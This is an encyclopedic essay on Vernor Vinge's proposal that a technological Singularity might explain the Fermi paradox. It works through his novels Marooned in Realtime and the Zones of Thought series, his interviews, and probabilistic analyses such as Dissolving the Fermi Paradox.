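# Vernor Vinge's singularity as an answer to the Fermi paradox

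## The Fermi paradox, the Singularity and "Marooned in Realtime" (1983–1986)

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, best known for arguing that technology would soon create minds greater than human, an event he called the Singularity. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he applied this idea to an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox, which asks why nobody has found a trace of alien civilizations when there are good reasons to expect many. He suggested that the aliens may be missing because every civilization that gets far enough quickly turns into something else. Vinge returned to the puzzle in later novels and, from 1993, outside fiction. Other writers have since built on the idea or rejected it.

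### The paradox and its arithmetic

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950, but other people developed the argument that bears his name. According to *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in 1977, in connection with Michael Hart's 1975 claim that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". Frank Tipler extended Hart's case in 1980, and Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler the next year when he ended NASA's program to search for alien intelligence. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* came out in 1986.

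The argument compares the time a single civilization would need to settle the whole galaxy with the time available. For the first, Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, takes a range of 1 million to 100 million years from Hart and Tipler. The lowest values come from Tipler's scheme of self-copying probes, which multiply exponentially because each builds more probes from the material of the planetary system it reaches. For the time available, Ćirković uses the age of the Earth, about 4.46 billion years. That is long enough to settle the galaxy about 45 times at the slowest rate and about 4,500 times at the fastest, yet no civilization seems to have settled it.

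Earth is also younger than most planets like it. Ćirković cites calculations that put the median age of Earth-like planets at about 6.4 billion years, 1.9 billion years older than Earth. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, uses an average age of 7 billion years, which gives a head start of 2.5 billion. Either head start is many times longer than the slowest settlement of the galaxy would take.

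Crawford also supposes that one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every year. About ten billion would then have appeared by now, one for roughly every ten stars, even if each lasted only a thousand years. Some of them should have passed through the Solar System. Crawford concludes that this optimistic rate is probably wrong.

The Fermi paradox concerns both the absence of alien visits to Earth and the absence of anything in the galaxy that looks artificial. Astronomers could in principle notice a distant civilization by a technosignature, an observable trace of technology such as a radio signal or the waste heat of an enormous structure.

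None of this is a contradiction without further assumptions, which Ćirković spells out. One is gradualism, the habit of treating the present as the key to the past and the future. Another, which he takes from the astronomer and novelist David Brin, is non-exclusivity, the rule that a good answer should need few independent causes to cover every civilization. "They all blow themselves up soon after discovering nuclear weapons" does badly by this rule because it needs a separate war on every planet, with no exceptions. A gamma-ray burst that sterilizes a large part of the galaxy does better because one event covers many planets.

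### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge first used the term "singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put it into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He lists the column in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. Physicists use the word "singularity" for a place where their equations stop giving usable answers, and Vinge meant that human foresight would fail in a similar way.

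Vinge stated the idea more fully ten years later in a talk for a NASA symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity". He described four ways the singularity might happen. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds, or a large network might do so together with its users. Links between people and machines might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

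For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it fast progress would only give people a glut of technical riches. The mathematician John von Neumann had already talked in the 1950s about accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, only more of it.

Speed is part of the reason a greater mind would make the future unknowable. Once such minds drive progress, they can also design their successors, and each round may take less time than the last. Vinge compared this with the earlier jump from natural selection, which tests solutions by letting animals live or die, to human thought, which lets people test them in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that run the tests faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

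But speed alone would only make the future arrive sooner. The stronger reason is a difference in kind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity". He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. A thousand years of its thoughts would probably never produce one human insight. If a strongly superhuman mind exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's, we can't work out what it will want, however carefully we extrapolate. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

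Vinge had run into the problem as a young author. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on the novel, describes how he tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell. Campbell rejected it with a note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

In the *Omni* column, Vinge complained that the Singularity makes "realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". He was thinking of novelists, but Hart and Tipler made the same kind of extrapolation about aliens in their arguments on the Fermi paradox. They assumed that a civilization roughly like ours would develop gradually and, given a few million years, fill the galaxy. If that extrapolation fails for humans because greater minds take over within a century or so, it also fails for any aliens who go the same way.

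That weakens the paradox without explaining the silence. A post-Singularity civilization is one that has created, or become, minds greater than those it started with. If nobody can know what such a civilization does, nobody can rule out that it does something visible, such as taking stars apart. The Singularity explains a silent galaxy only if nearly all such civilizations also disappear from view, and do so almost permanently. Vinge tried out that added assumption in fiction.

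### The empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime*, the sequel to *The Peace War* (1984), is a murder mystery set fifty million years from now. The plot depends on the bobble, a mirrored sphere inside which time stops for a set period. Until it bursts, nothing outside can affect its contents, and the people inside do not age or notice anything, so they can use it to travel forward in time but not back.

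Vinge's *Gestrandet in der Realzeit* (2018), the German edition of the novel, opens with a rescue. About a hundred people on the losing side of a war bobbled themselves in 2048, meaning to skip fifty years, but because of a mistake the sphere will last some fifty million. By the time of the rescue, the drifting crust has carried it forty kilometers down, to the edge of the molten rock. The rescuers bring it up with a long series of hundred-megaton bombs. It reaches the surface undamaged and will not open for several thousand more years.

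The device also lets Vinge get around Campbell's objection by writing about ordinary people who had jumped over the Singularity, which he could not depict itself. In the *Omni* column he had suggested that novelists could also use a nuclear war to hold back progress, and the history behind these books includes a world war in 1997 followed by terrible plagues.

People were in bobbles for many reasons. Some were fleeing punishment, some were victims of a crime, and the Dasgupta brothers wanted their investments to grow for a few centuries. Most first jumps were short, into the 24th, 25th or 26th century. But at some point in the 23rd century the rest of humanity disappeared, and the travelers who emerged soon afterward found ruins. The badly equipped starved or lived a few miserable years among the collapsing buildings. Others bobbled themselves again, hoping civilization would recover, but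 found more forest each time.

Only those who had left near the end of the 22nd century could keep going indefinitely. By then a single person could own more than whole nations had owned in the 20th. Two of these "high-techs", Yelén and Marta Korolev, have spent fifty million years collecting stragglers. When the story begins, their town holds everybody, which is fewer than two hundred people. The hundred in the buried bobble would bring the total to roughly 300, the number given in Publishers Weekly's review of *Marooned in Realtime*.

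Then someone tampers with the colony's machines so that Marta stays outside when the others jump ahead. She dies alone on a deserted Earth. Wil Brierson, a 21st-century policeman, has to find out who did it. As he questions the high-techs, he also hears what each of them thinks became of humanity. The book sets this locked-room mystery within a larger one, in which the whole human species has disappeared and left no clear sign of how.

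Vinge sets out the rival theories at a party in the second chapter. The archaeologist Juan Chanson believes that aliens attacked a somehow helpless population. He has spent centuries interviewing travelers, and he cites physical evidence: a crater fifty kilometers wide where Los Angeles stood, a lake in place of Beijing, traces of nuclear explosions, some graffiti about an invasion, and a punched metal tape from Charon, the moon of Pluto. Rohan Dasgupta objects that he and his brother came out in 2465, perhaps two centuries after the event, and saw Delhi in ruins with no mark of nuclear or laser weapons. Chanson answers that they saw only a small part of the evidence. The painter Monica Raines, who has a low opinion of people, readily believes that humanity killed itself.

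The remaining theory is that humanity became something greater and left. Young Tammy Robinson, born ten million years after the event, calls it "the Singularity" and remarks that Chanson's name for it means mass death, so each name implies a different explanation of what happened.

The craters are evidence against a calm departure, but panic, or a quarrel over who was to go, could have destroyed a few cities while most people left in some other way. The ruins of Delhi show no weapon marks, which makes a worldwide war less likely, though an attacker would not need to bomb every town. Written records might have settled the question, but 23rd-century storage media decayed within decades, and Chanson has fewer documents from that age than historians have from the Maya.

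One of the party guests stumbles on a weakness in Chanson's theory when she asks what became of the aliens if they did it. The Earth has been open to settlement for fifty million years since, half the longest time Ćirković allows for settling the entire galaxy, yet no aliens have moved in. The theory can be saved by supposing that the attackers wanted rivals dead and had no use for land. But then a powerful, hostile civilization would have stayed out of sight for all that time, which raises the Fermi paradox again, this time about the attackers.

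### What Tunç Blumenthal and Della Lu knew

Tunç Blumenthal matters because he left later than any of the others, in the last years before the disappearance. The novel describes those years only briefly. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, one group of people in the early 23rd century, already somewhat more than human, was learning to distill antimatter directly from the Sun and to build a time machine. Two years later, another group, slightly more intelligent than the first, found such projects boring.

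That is good evidence of acceleration but poor evidence about the ending. It fits a civilization on its way to something beyond human understanding, but it also fits one that had begun to handle antimatter in bulk. Antimatter turns entirely into energy when it touches ordinary matter, so people who can handle it in bulk can destroy themselves far more thoroughly than any nuclear power could.

Astronomers searching for technosignatures hope to notice vast engineering, such as work on a star, from a distance. In *Marooned in Realtime*, people take up this work and lose interest within a couple of years. If other civilizations passed through this stage as quickly, an observer would have to be looking at the right star in the right few years out of billions.

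Della Lu went to look for other intelligent life. She has lived some 9,000 years of her own time, most of it alone in space. Long periods in a bobble spread those years over the millions since humanity vanished. She reports that intelligence is extremely rare. She found two other civilizations, both long dead, and their remains suggested that they had vanished much as humanity did, but she found no proof of the cause.

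Lu and Blumenthal both lean toward transcendence, and according to the 2012 essay, so does Vinge, "though he doesn't ever come out and say so". Some readers treat the matter as settled. Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), writes that everyone "disappeared in a Singularity", and SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares the novel's Earth to a playground that an evolving humanity has abandoned. This is the natural reading, and probably the one Vinge wanted, but it is still an interpretation. The blurb of the German edition presents aliens, war and a Singularity as open questions.

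### What the evidence would show if it were real

An astronomer who came home with Lu's findings would naturally infer that the three disappearances, on three unconnected worlds, had something in common. That is the right kind of explanation under the rule of non-exclusivity, and a tendency built into technology itself would qualify.

A single fleet of hostile machines moving from star to star would also explain all three worlds, and with one cause, whereas the Singularity needs a separate event on each. Ćirković counts "deadly probes" of this sort among the serious hypotheses. Lu's ruins therefore support Chanson's view about as well as they support Lu's. They also support Raines's view, if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. The parallel disappearances suggest a common cause but don't show whether the inhabitants died or moved on.

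Some of this pattern would appear no matter what ended the civilizations. If civilizations last a few thousand years and the explorer arrives at a random moment in a galaxy's history, she will almost always be too early or too late, so she should expect to find only ruins. The abruptness of the endings and the absence of anything visible after them are more informative.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard rule of thumb that starts from complete ignorance about how often civilizations vanish. Given three disappearances out of three, it puts the chance that the next civilization will vanish too at 4 in 5. Resolving the Fermi paradox requires a figure much closer to certainty. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that self-destruction would do little to resolve the puzzle if only 99% of civilizations annihilated themselves. Out of Crawford's ten billion, a hundred million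 would survive. Transcendence has to meet the same standard, because a few civilizations that stayed behind and spread would be enough to end the silence.

If civilizations are rare, a Singularity does not have to remove them very reliably to explain an empty galaxy. If humanity and Lu's two ruins were the only civilizations the galaxy had ever produced, a process with a 90% chance of removing each one would still leave the galaxy empty 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Vinge's novel therefore contains two explanations, and rarity, the less famous one, may matter more than the Singularity. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that, once we take the scientific uncertainties seriously, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, in which case no Singularity would be needed to explain the absence of others.

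Lu's finds do not imply rarity quite that extreme, though. Her nine thousand years of waking life come to about 3.3 million days. If she had visited a new star every day, she would have seen roughly one in thirty thousand of the galaxy's stars, assuming a hundred billion in all. Two finds would then suggest some sixty thousand civilizations across the galaxy's history, or fewer if she went to the promising stars first. That is far below ten billion, but for an even chance that none of the sixty thousand survived to spread, each one's odds of escape would have to be about 1 in 87,000. On these figures, rarity explains nearly all of the missing aliens, but the Singularity must explain the rest with almost no exceptions, which three cases can't establish.

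The novel also leaves open whether the vanished people still exist. Lu cannot say whether they went somewhere, changed into something that nobody knows how to look for, or ceased to exist. In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results of a Singularity, so even if Brierson had known that a Singularity had occurred, he would not have known whether his family's descendants had died.

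One experiment could help, and it is the reason the town exists. Yelén and Marta Korolev want the colony not only to keep the species going but to grow until it can have its own Singularity. This time, anyone curious about what happens could stay outside the bobbles and find out. At the end of the story, the colony is battered, still tiny, and far from a Singularity.

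## The Zones of Thought and a silence explained by location (1988–2011)

Vinge liked stories on the grand scale of the British novelist Olaf Stapledon's, but his own forecast made them hard to write. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that interstellar empires "now appear likely to be post-human-era events", and that neither he nor his readers were post-human. He found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilization that had not yet had its Singularity. If greater-than-human minds arrive within decades, hardly anyone recognizably human will have time to settle other stars.

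Vinge had already used one solution, a disaster that holds back technology, in the Realtime books. The other was to make progress depend on location, which he called a "gimmick" and "a very tunable restriction on progress". He divided the galaxy into regions, the Zones of Thought, each with its own physical limits on speed and intelligence.

The Zones first appeared in "The Blabber", a story about a colony founded by emigrants from the American Great Lakes. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again* (2017), the story came out in the Winter 1988 issue of *New Destinies*, a paperback magazine. Vinge then built three novels on the idea: *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *The Children of the Sky* (2011).

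### The four Zones

The Unthinking Depths lie at the center of the galaxy, and human-level thought is impossible there. A ship that strays into them never gets out, because its crew can no longer work the controls. The Slow Zone surrounds the Depths and contains Earth. Human minds work there, but nothing can travel faster than light and machines cannot become true minds.

Farther out is the Beyond, where ships and messages travel faster than light. A network called the Known Net connects a vast number of civilizations there. A ship in *A Fire Upon the Deep* leaves port at almost fifty light-years per hour, about 440,000 times the speed of light, and slows down as it descends toward the Slow Zone. The outermost region, the Transcend, is home to the superhuman minds that people in the Beyond call Powers.

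Readers disagree about how intelligent machines can be in the Beyond. According to SF Encyclopedia, they can be superhuman. Clute (2020), introducing a new edition of the novel, writes that they can become conscious there, but according to Stratigery's blog post *A Fire Upon the Deep*, sentient machines are possible only in the Transcend.

The novel supports the strictest of these readings. In a passage reprinted in *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024), its human heroine, Ravna Bergsndot, mentions goods that only "close-to-sentient factories" at the Top can make. When she meets a device built for use at the Bottom of the Beyond, she expects "nothing sentient about it". In another passage, found in SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a plantlike trader named Blueshell explains that recipes for using the Transcend safely can't be properly examined outside it, and that they become sentient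 when run on the machines they describe. Machines therefore improve with height, coming close to sentience at the Top of the Beyond but reaching it only in the Transcend. A civilization in the Beyond can be rich, old and very advanced, but it has to move to the Transcend to have a Singularity.

### Why Earth hears nothing

This geography offers a simple explanation for why Earth hears nothing. Civilizations in the busy part of the galaxy communicate faster than light, and their messages cannot enter the Slow Zone. Ships from the Beyond also can't travel faster than light once they cross the border, and may need lifetimes to get back out. Stratigery's post attributes the Fermi paradox in Vinge's universe to these limits.

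Ordinary light and radio should still get through. According to EBSCO's article on the novel, the speed of light limits every transfer of information in the Slow Zone. That limit would only delay a signal. Light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, and Clute describes the Beyond as home to millions of species for billions of years. Light from nearly all of that history would have had time to reach our telescopes.

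Some of it should be easy to notice. According to one warning on the Known Net, any site that has processed an infected message should destroy itself and its neighbors, even though this means "the destruction of solar systems". Astronomers on Earth would eventually see the flashes. They might also notice the waste heat from large industries, which no civilization can avoid producing.

The novels suggest some partial answers. People with a faster-than-light network have little reason to broadcast by radio, and they would gain nothing by beaming messages at worlds that could not reply for thousands of years. The Beyond also lies in the galaxy's outskirts, where stars are sparse. These points could account for the lack of radio messages, but they do not explain why we see no waste heat or exploding solar systems. Vinge's physics explains the absence of visitors and messages much better than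 the absence of these other technosignatures.

Explaining the silence by location also doesn't refute Hart and Tipler's argument, which already assumes ships or probes slower than light. Civilizations near Earth in the Slow Zone would have had time to get here, so something else must have kept them away.

### Why the Powers go quiet

People in the Beyond also have a silence to explain, because their most advanced neighbors keep leaving. Clute writes that whole civilizations of the upper Beyond "have a habit of transcending", and those below lose sight of them. The departing civilizations move to the Transcend, become Powers and do things that nobody lower down can understand.

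Ravna compares the lower Zones to a deep ocean whose creatures live too far down for beings on the surface to reach effectively. She asks, in a line included in Goodreads' *A Fire Upon the Deep Quotes*, how long a fish would have to study to understand human motivation. The comparison resembles the dog's mind in Vinge's 1993 talk, but from the dog's point of view. She also thinks that nearly all Powers have better things to do than exterminate "cockroaches in the wild".

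matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* reprints a passage from the novel that gives Powers a normal "lifespan" of only about ten years. Vinge's quotation marks suggest that observers in the Beyond cannot be sure a Power has died, because one that had lost interest would look the same to them.

The idea that greater minds soon stop dealing with lesser ones is the part of the cosmology that resembles the Singularity explanation of the Fermi paradox, and it could be true in our own universe. Earth's isolation, by contrast, depends on invented physics, and that explanation fails if the Zones do not exist. A 2011 blog post, *A Fire Upon The Deep — Retrospective and E-book*, holds that the Singularity plays no role in the novel, but this is true only of the foreground of the plot. One of the post's commenters objected that the Powers are post-Singularity beings. In an email discussion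 of the book, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), writing under a pen name adapted from one of its characters, had likewise described every Power as a High Beyond civilization that had passed through the Singularity.

Even so, the Powers are not very silent. One of them, Old One, contacts a communications company in the Beyond and rebuilds a dead man, Pham Nuwen, as its agent. About once a century, the Known Net records a "Class Two perversion", a malevolent Power that preys on the civilizations below it. If each lasts ten years, one would be active about a tenth of the time.

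In the novel, human researchers reading an archive in the Low Transcend wake the Blight, a perversion that ruled a large dominion five billion years earlier. It kills Old One and absorbs whole civilizations. If perversions had arisen at the usual rate since its first defeat, there would have been some fifty million of them, and nearly all would have burned out as expected. The Blight does not burn out, and it alone endangers a large part of the galaxy.

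According to the matt.sh commentary, Vinge needed the Zones to explain why no single, exponentially growing machine mind had already taken over the galaxy. On this reading, a Singularity without limits on computation would fill the sky with one civilization. The Earth of *Marooned in Realtime* suggests that a Singularity empties a world, while the Blight suggests that it can do the opposite. Vinge could write both books without contradicting himself because he thought greater minds were unpredictable.

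The heroes stop the Blight with Countermeasure, a device that "something beyond the Powers" designed. It pushes the Slow Zone outward by what Pham guesses is a thousand light-years, or perhaps ten thousand. The surge traps the Blight and cuts off an enormous number of innocent worlds, many of which die when their machines fail. Because the surge silences thousands of civilizations at once, it would fare well under the rule of non-exclusivity, but it is fictional. In *The Children of the Sky*, set about ten years later, the Blight's stranded fleet has occasional bursts of speed that should now be impossible, so the barrier may be imperfect.

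### A galaxy without machine minds

*A Deepness in the Sky* takes place about thirty thousand years before *A Fire Upon the Deep* and entirely inside the Slow Zone. Its characters don't know that the Zones exist. As *A Finite Future* (2011) explains, artificial intelligence, faster-than-light travel and true nanotechnology are impossible in the Slow Zone. Vinge thus wrote about a human future in which the Singularity never comes, a possibility he also discussed in a 2007 talk.

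Progress has not stopped completely. The Qeng Ho, a culture of interstellar traders, have thousands of years of accumulated software, which specialists called programmer-archaeologists search for pieces to reuse. Their rivals, the Emergents, make up for the lack of thinking machines by enslaving people. They use a controlled brain disease to produce "Focus", an obsession with a single subject that makes people brilliant but reduces them to tools. According to *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, the novel presents the Focused as an alternative to artificial intelligence, which would be too rigid and uncreative for the work.

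Planetary civilizations rise, collapse and start again. Pham Nuwen, shown here in his first life, has spent that life trying to end the cycle by uniting human space in a lasting empire. He thinks Focus is the tool he needs, until he learns what it does to its victims and gives it up.

Repeated collapse would not be enough to explain a quiet galaxy, because the outcome depends on how many new settlements each world founds before it falls. Suppose the average is 1.1, and each round of settlement and collapse takes 10,000 years. One world would become a hundred billion after 266 rounds, or 2.7 million years. Distance and crowding would slow this down, but the process could take up to 100 million years without exceeding the slowest of Hart and Tipler's estimates. Collapse keeps a galaxy empty only if worlds found fewer than one new settlement each on average, and the Qeng Ho make that less likely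 by trading with recovering planets and helping to hold human culture together.

Humans in this novel have spread to many stars. In thousands of years of travel before they reach the spiderlike inhabitants of the planet Arachna, they have found only one other intelligent species, and it had no technology. The rarity of intelligent life seems to explain much of the silence, as it does with Della Lu's two dead civilizations.

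By the end, Pham has decided to look for the source of Arachna's strange star near the galactic center, where he thinks an advanced civilization is most likely to live. Readers of the earlier novel know that he is heading for the Unthinking Depths. His reasoning is sensible, since stars are closer together near the center, and an astronomer choosing where to point a telescope might think the same way.

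### Would a real Power obey the Zones?

In November 1996, members of an email list argued about whether the Powers were believable. In *Re: Zones of Thought*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) argued that they were not. He wrote that a real Power would not let the Zones stop it, fall to the Blight unawares or fade out after ten years, and that it would understand enough physics to rewrite the Zones whenever it liked. Yudkowsky was willing to accept the Zones, which only assume that the universe contains something we don't know about, but not the assumption that it contains something the Powers didn't know about. He thought Vinge had assumed this for the sake of the plot.

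Michael Lorrey (1996) replied the next day that even a very clever mind has to obey the laws of its universe, and that any loophole it finds is part of those laws. It also has to reason from the information it has, some of which will be false, so a Power could be deceived on a galactic network full of lies. Lorrey added that the humans in the story had a Power's help and the advantage of being there in person. Another member of the list, Crosby (1996), compared the Zones to boundaries on the scale of solar systems and galaxies, and thought that beings able to rewrite them would have to treat even intelligent galaxies as ants.

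Lorrey is right that intelligence cannot change a law of nature, but the Zones are a poor example of such a law. Countermeasure moves their boundary, and an unknown mind designed it to do so. So in Vinge's plot, as Yudkowsky argued, a great enough mind could change the Zones, but that mind is one level above the Powers.

The ten-year lifespan matters more for the Fermi paradox, and Lorrey did not defend it. Yudkowsky's only argument against it was the general superiority of a Power. He had opened by comparing Vinge writing about a Power to an amoeba writing about a human. If that comparison is fair, it applies to Yudkowsky's own prediction that Powers will persist, as well as to Vinge's.

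### Moving outward under known physics

Clute traces Vinge's idea that intelligence depends on location to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954). In that novel, the Solar System drifts out of a region of space that had always hampered electrical processes, including those in the brain, and everyone on Earth suddenly becomes far more intelligent. Anderson's Earth leaves the region once, by accident, whereas Vinge's zones are permanent and civilizations can cross their borders on purpose.

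In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed a similar map that assumes only known physics. They also assumed that advanced civilizations come to care above all about processing information. They argued that these civilizations would tend to migrate toward the outer parts of the galaxy, and that this would be the best place to search for them.

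The main attraction is the cold. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is proportional to temperature, so a computer running at the limit could do thirty times as much with the same energy at 10 kelvin as at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

This galaxy closely resembles Vinge's, since in both the greatest minds live on the outskirts and Earth is too far in. But Vinge's Powers cannot live in the Slow Zone, while Ćirković and Bradbury's civilizations would merely find the inner galaxy inefficient. They could leave machines or colonies behind, and even a few that did so would be visible. They could also get most of the gain near home, because interstellar space near the Sun is already very cold. Cooling from 300 degrees to 15 multiplies the computation by twenty, and cooling further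 to 10 adds only another half. For this to explain the silence, nearly every civilization would have to value that last gain enough to cross thousands of light-years for it.

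## What Vinge himself said about the Fermi paradox (1993–2007)

In his novels, Vinge could give each explanation of the Fermi paradox to a different character. When people asked what he himself believed, his answers were short and changed from year to year.

Vinge's best-known essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), never mentions the Fermi paradox. Aliens appear only in a source note about his attempt to trace the "Meta-Golden Rule", the statistician I. J. Good's advice to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The search had led him to writings on how law might apply to extraterrestrials.

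### Changing answers

In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in *Wired*, Kevin Kelly asked Vinge whether he saw any evidence that we are heading toward a singularity. Vinge replied that the Singularity "may explain Fermi's paradox". He said there had long been two theories, that civilizations exterminate themselves or that they become so weird that nobody can interact with them. He had come to take the second much more seriously because he could see humans "becoming weird" before his eyes.

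Kelly had asked for evidence about our future, so Vinge was treating the silent sky as evidence for the Singularity while also using the Singularity to explain the silent sky. That is circular unless something else supports one of the two. The only other support he offered was the change he saw around him, which is evidence from one civilization that had not yet had its Singularity. Also, if aliens were too weird to talk to, that would explain why we have had no conversations with them, but not why we see none of their waste heat.

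In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on the Singularity in 1998. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. One of them, David Brin, saw three possible futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a traditional society that discourages exploration. Vinge replied that self-destruction seemed quite plausible to him, and that intelligence as "a self-lethal adaptation" would explain the Fermi paradox better than the Singularity would.

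Vinge didn't say why he now ranked the Singularity below its main rival, self-destruction. One possible reason is that a Singularity leaves beings who could make far more noise than before, while a civilization that kills itself leaves nobody to make any. He warned that his conjectures in these replies were not consistent with one another, so he may not have meant the ranking as a retraction.

By 2002, Vinge would not commit to one explanation of the paradox. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that humans are the first intelligent species, so searches for alien signals will fail. When the host, the science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois, asked Vinge whether he felt the same way, Vinge said he was "not that confident of any particular explanation".

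He then listed some possibilities. We may be the first. Or we may be nowhere near the first, and for that case he pointed to Robert Charles Wilson's novel *Darwinia* and Hans Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace", which both raise the possibility that our world is a simulation run by much greater minds. Or there may be enormous disasters that we know nothing about because only the lucky survive to look back. He did not repeat his suggestion that the others had become too weird.

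### Two mysteries as duals

In the 2003 interview, Blaschke asked whether extraterrestrials face a Singularity too. Vinge called the Singularity a mystery about "near-future time" and the Fermi paradox a mystery about interstellar space, and said he saw them as "almost" the dual of each other. His slides for an April 2005 talk to the computing association USENIX omit the "almost" and give the idea one line, "The Singularity as the dual of Fermi's Paradox", without explanation (Vinge, 2005).

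Mathematicians call two problems dual when exchanging certain parts of one turns it into the other, so that progress on either helps with both. In projective geometry, for instance, swapping the words "point" and "line" in a true theorem gives another true theorem. Vinge's version swaps time and space. We don't know what our civilization will be like in a few centuries or what civilizations around other stars are like now. But most of those civilizations, if they exist, are much older than ours and have already been through whatever corresponds to our next few centuries.

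So an answer to either question would bear on the other. If astronomers found a million-year-old civilization of ordinary biological people, the Singularity would look much less inevitable. If superhuman minds appeared on Earth and soon lost interest in the physical world, a quiet galaxy would seem less strange. If they instead began taking the planets apart for materials, we would have more reason to think nobody had come before us.

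The comparison is looser than a mathematical duality. We will find out what happens on Earth if we wait, but we may never detect another civilization, however long we watch the sky. And if no others exist, we can't learn about our future from older ones.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge argued that self-sufficient settlements away from Earth are humanity's best hope of long-term survival (Vinge 2007). He accepted the objection that this plan assumes "the real estate there is not already in use". He called the possibility of the Singularity and the question of whether we are alone "two of the most important practical mysteries that we face". A plan to settle space over thousands of years depends on both, since aliens may already occupy the territory and a Singularity would make planning that far ahead impractical.

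Most of the talk was about futures in which the Singularity never comes. Programmers fail to find software that can exploit faster machines, big projects collapse in ever more spectacular ways, and hardware stops improving because nobody can use it. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams". Afterward, a return to nuclear standoff might destroy civilization, or people might enjoy a long golden age. He thought a cycle of collapse and recovery, which he called "The Wheel of Time", was much more plausible than the golden age.

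He also thought people in such a future could reach the stars, even in slow ships. Hundreds or thousands of human societies with separate histories could then keep in touch using 1980s radio technology. This is close to the busy galaxy that Hart and Tipler expected. A civilization that survives without a Singularity may therefore be the easiest kind to notice, and the silence is some evidence that few such civilizations exist.

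Vinge never settled on an answer. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), Raymond McCauley asked him why we aren't "hip-deep in advanced alien civilizations". Vinge said the Zones were just a fiction to make his stories possible, and that he had "no idea what the answer is". He still called the Fermi question "the space-like analog" of speculation about our own future.

### The argument in four premises

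Vinge's remarks suggest an argument that he did not write out in full. To explain the silence with the Singularity, one has to hold that:

1. Technological civilizations arise elsewhere.
2. Most of those that survive soon create superhuman minds.
3. Such minds do nothing that we would notice or recognize.
4. There are almost no exceptions.

Vinge was undecided about whether other civilizations exist, as his 2002 list shows. He often said that humans would probably create superhuman minds if they survived. At a conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) called this "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He came close to extending the claim to aliens when he told Blaschke that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilization that had not had its Singularity. In 1995 and 1998 he suggested that we might be unable to interact with such minds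 or to recognize them. The singularity can explain the Fermi paradox only if there are almost no exceptions, which Vinge did not claim in any of these remarks.

### Is anyone missing?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord questioned whether we should expect other civilizations at all. People usually estimate their number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilization stays detectable. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, although some factors are uncertain by many powers of ten.

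The three researchers used a simple example to show how badly this can mislead. In it, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilizations, and the probability of finding none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the whole product tiny.

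With ranges meant to reflect current science, the effect is much stronger. The mean estimate is 27 million detectable civilizations in our galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Including it raises these figures to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on which observations one counts.

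The 99.6% figure assumes that civilizations would have spread this far by now, which makes the lack of settlement near us evidence that they don't exist. If Vinge is right and they go quiet after a Singularity instead, the lack of settlement is only weak evidence, and the chance that we are alone stays near 52%. These results therefore make the Singularity explanation much less necessary, but they don't refute it.

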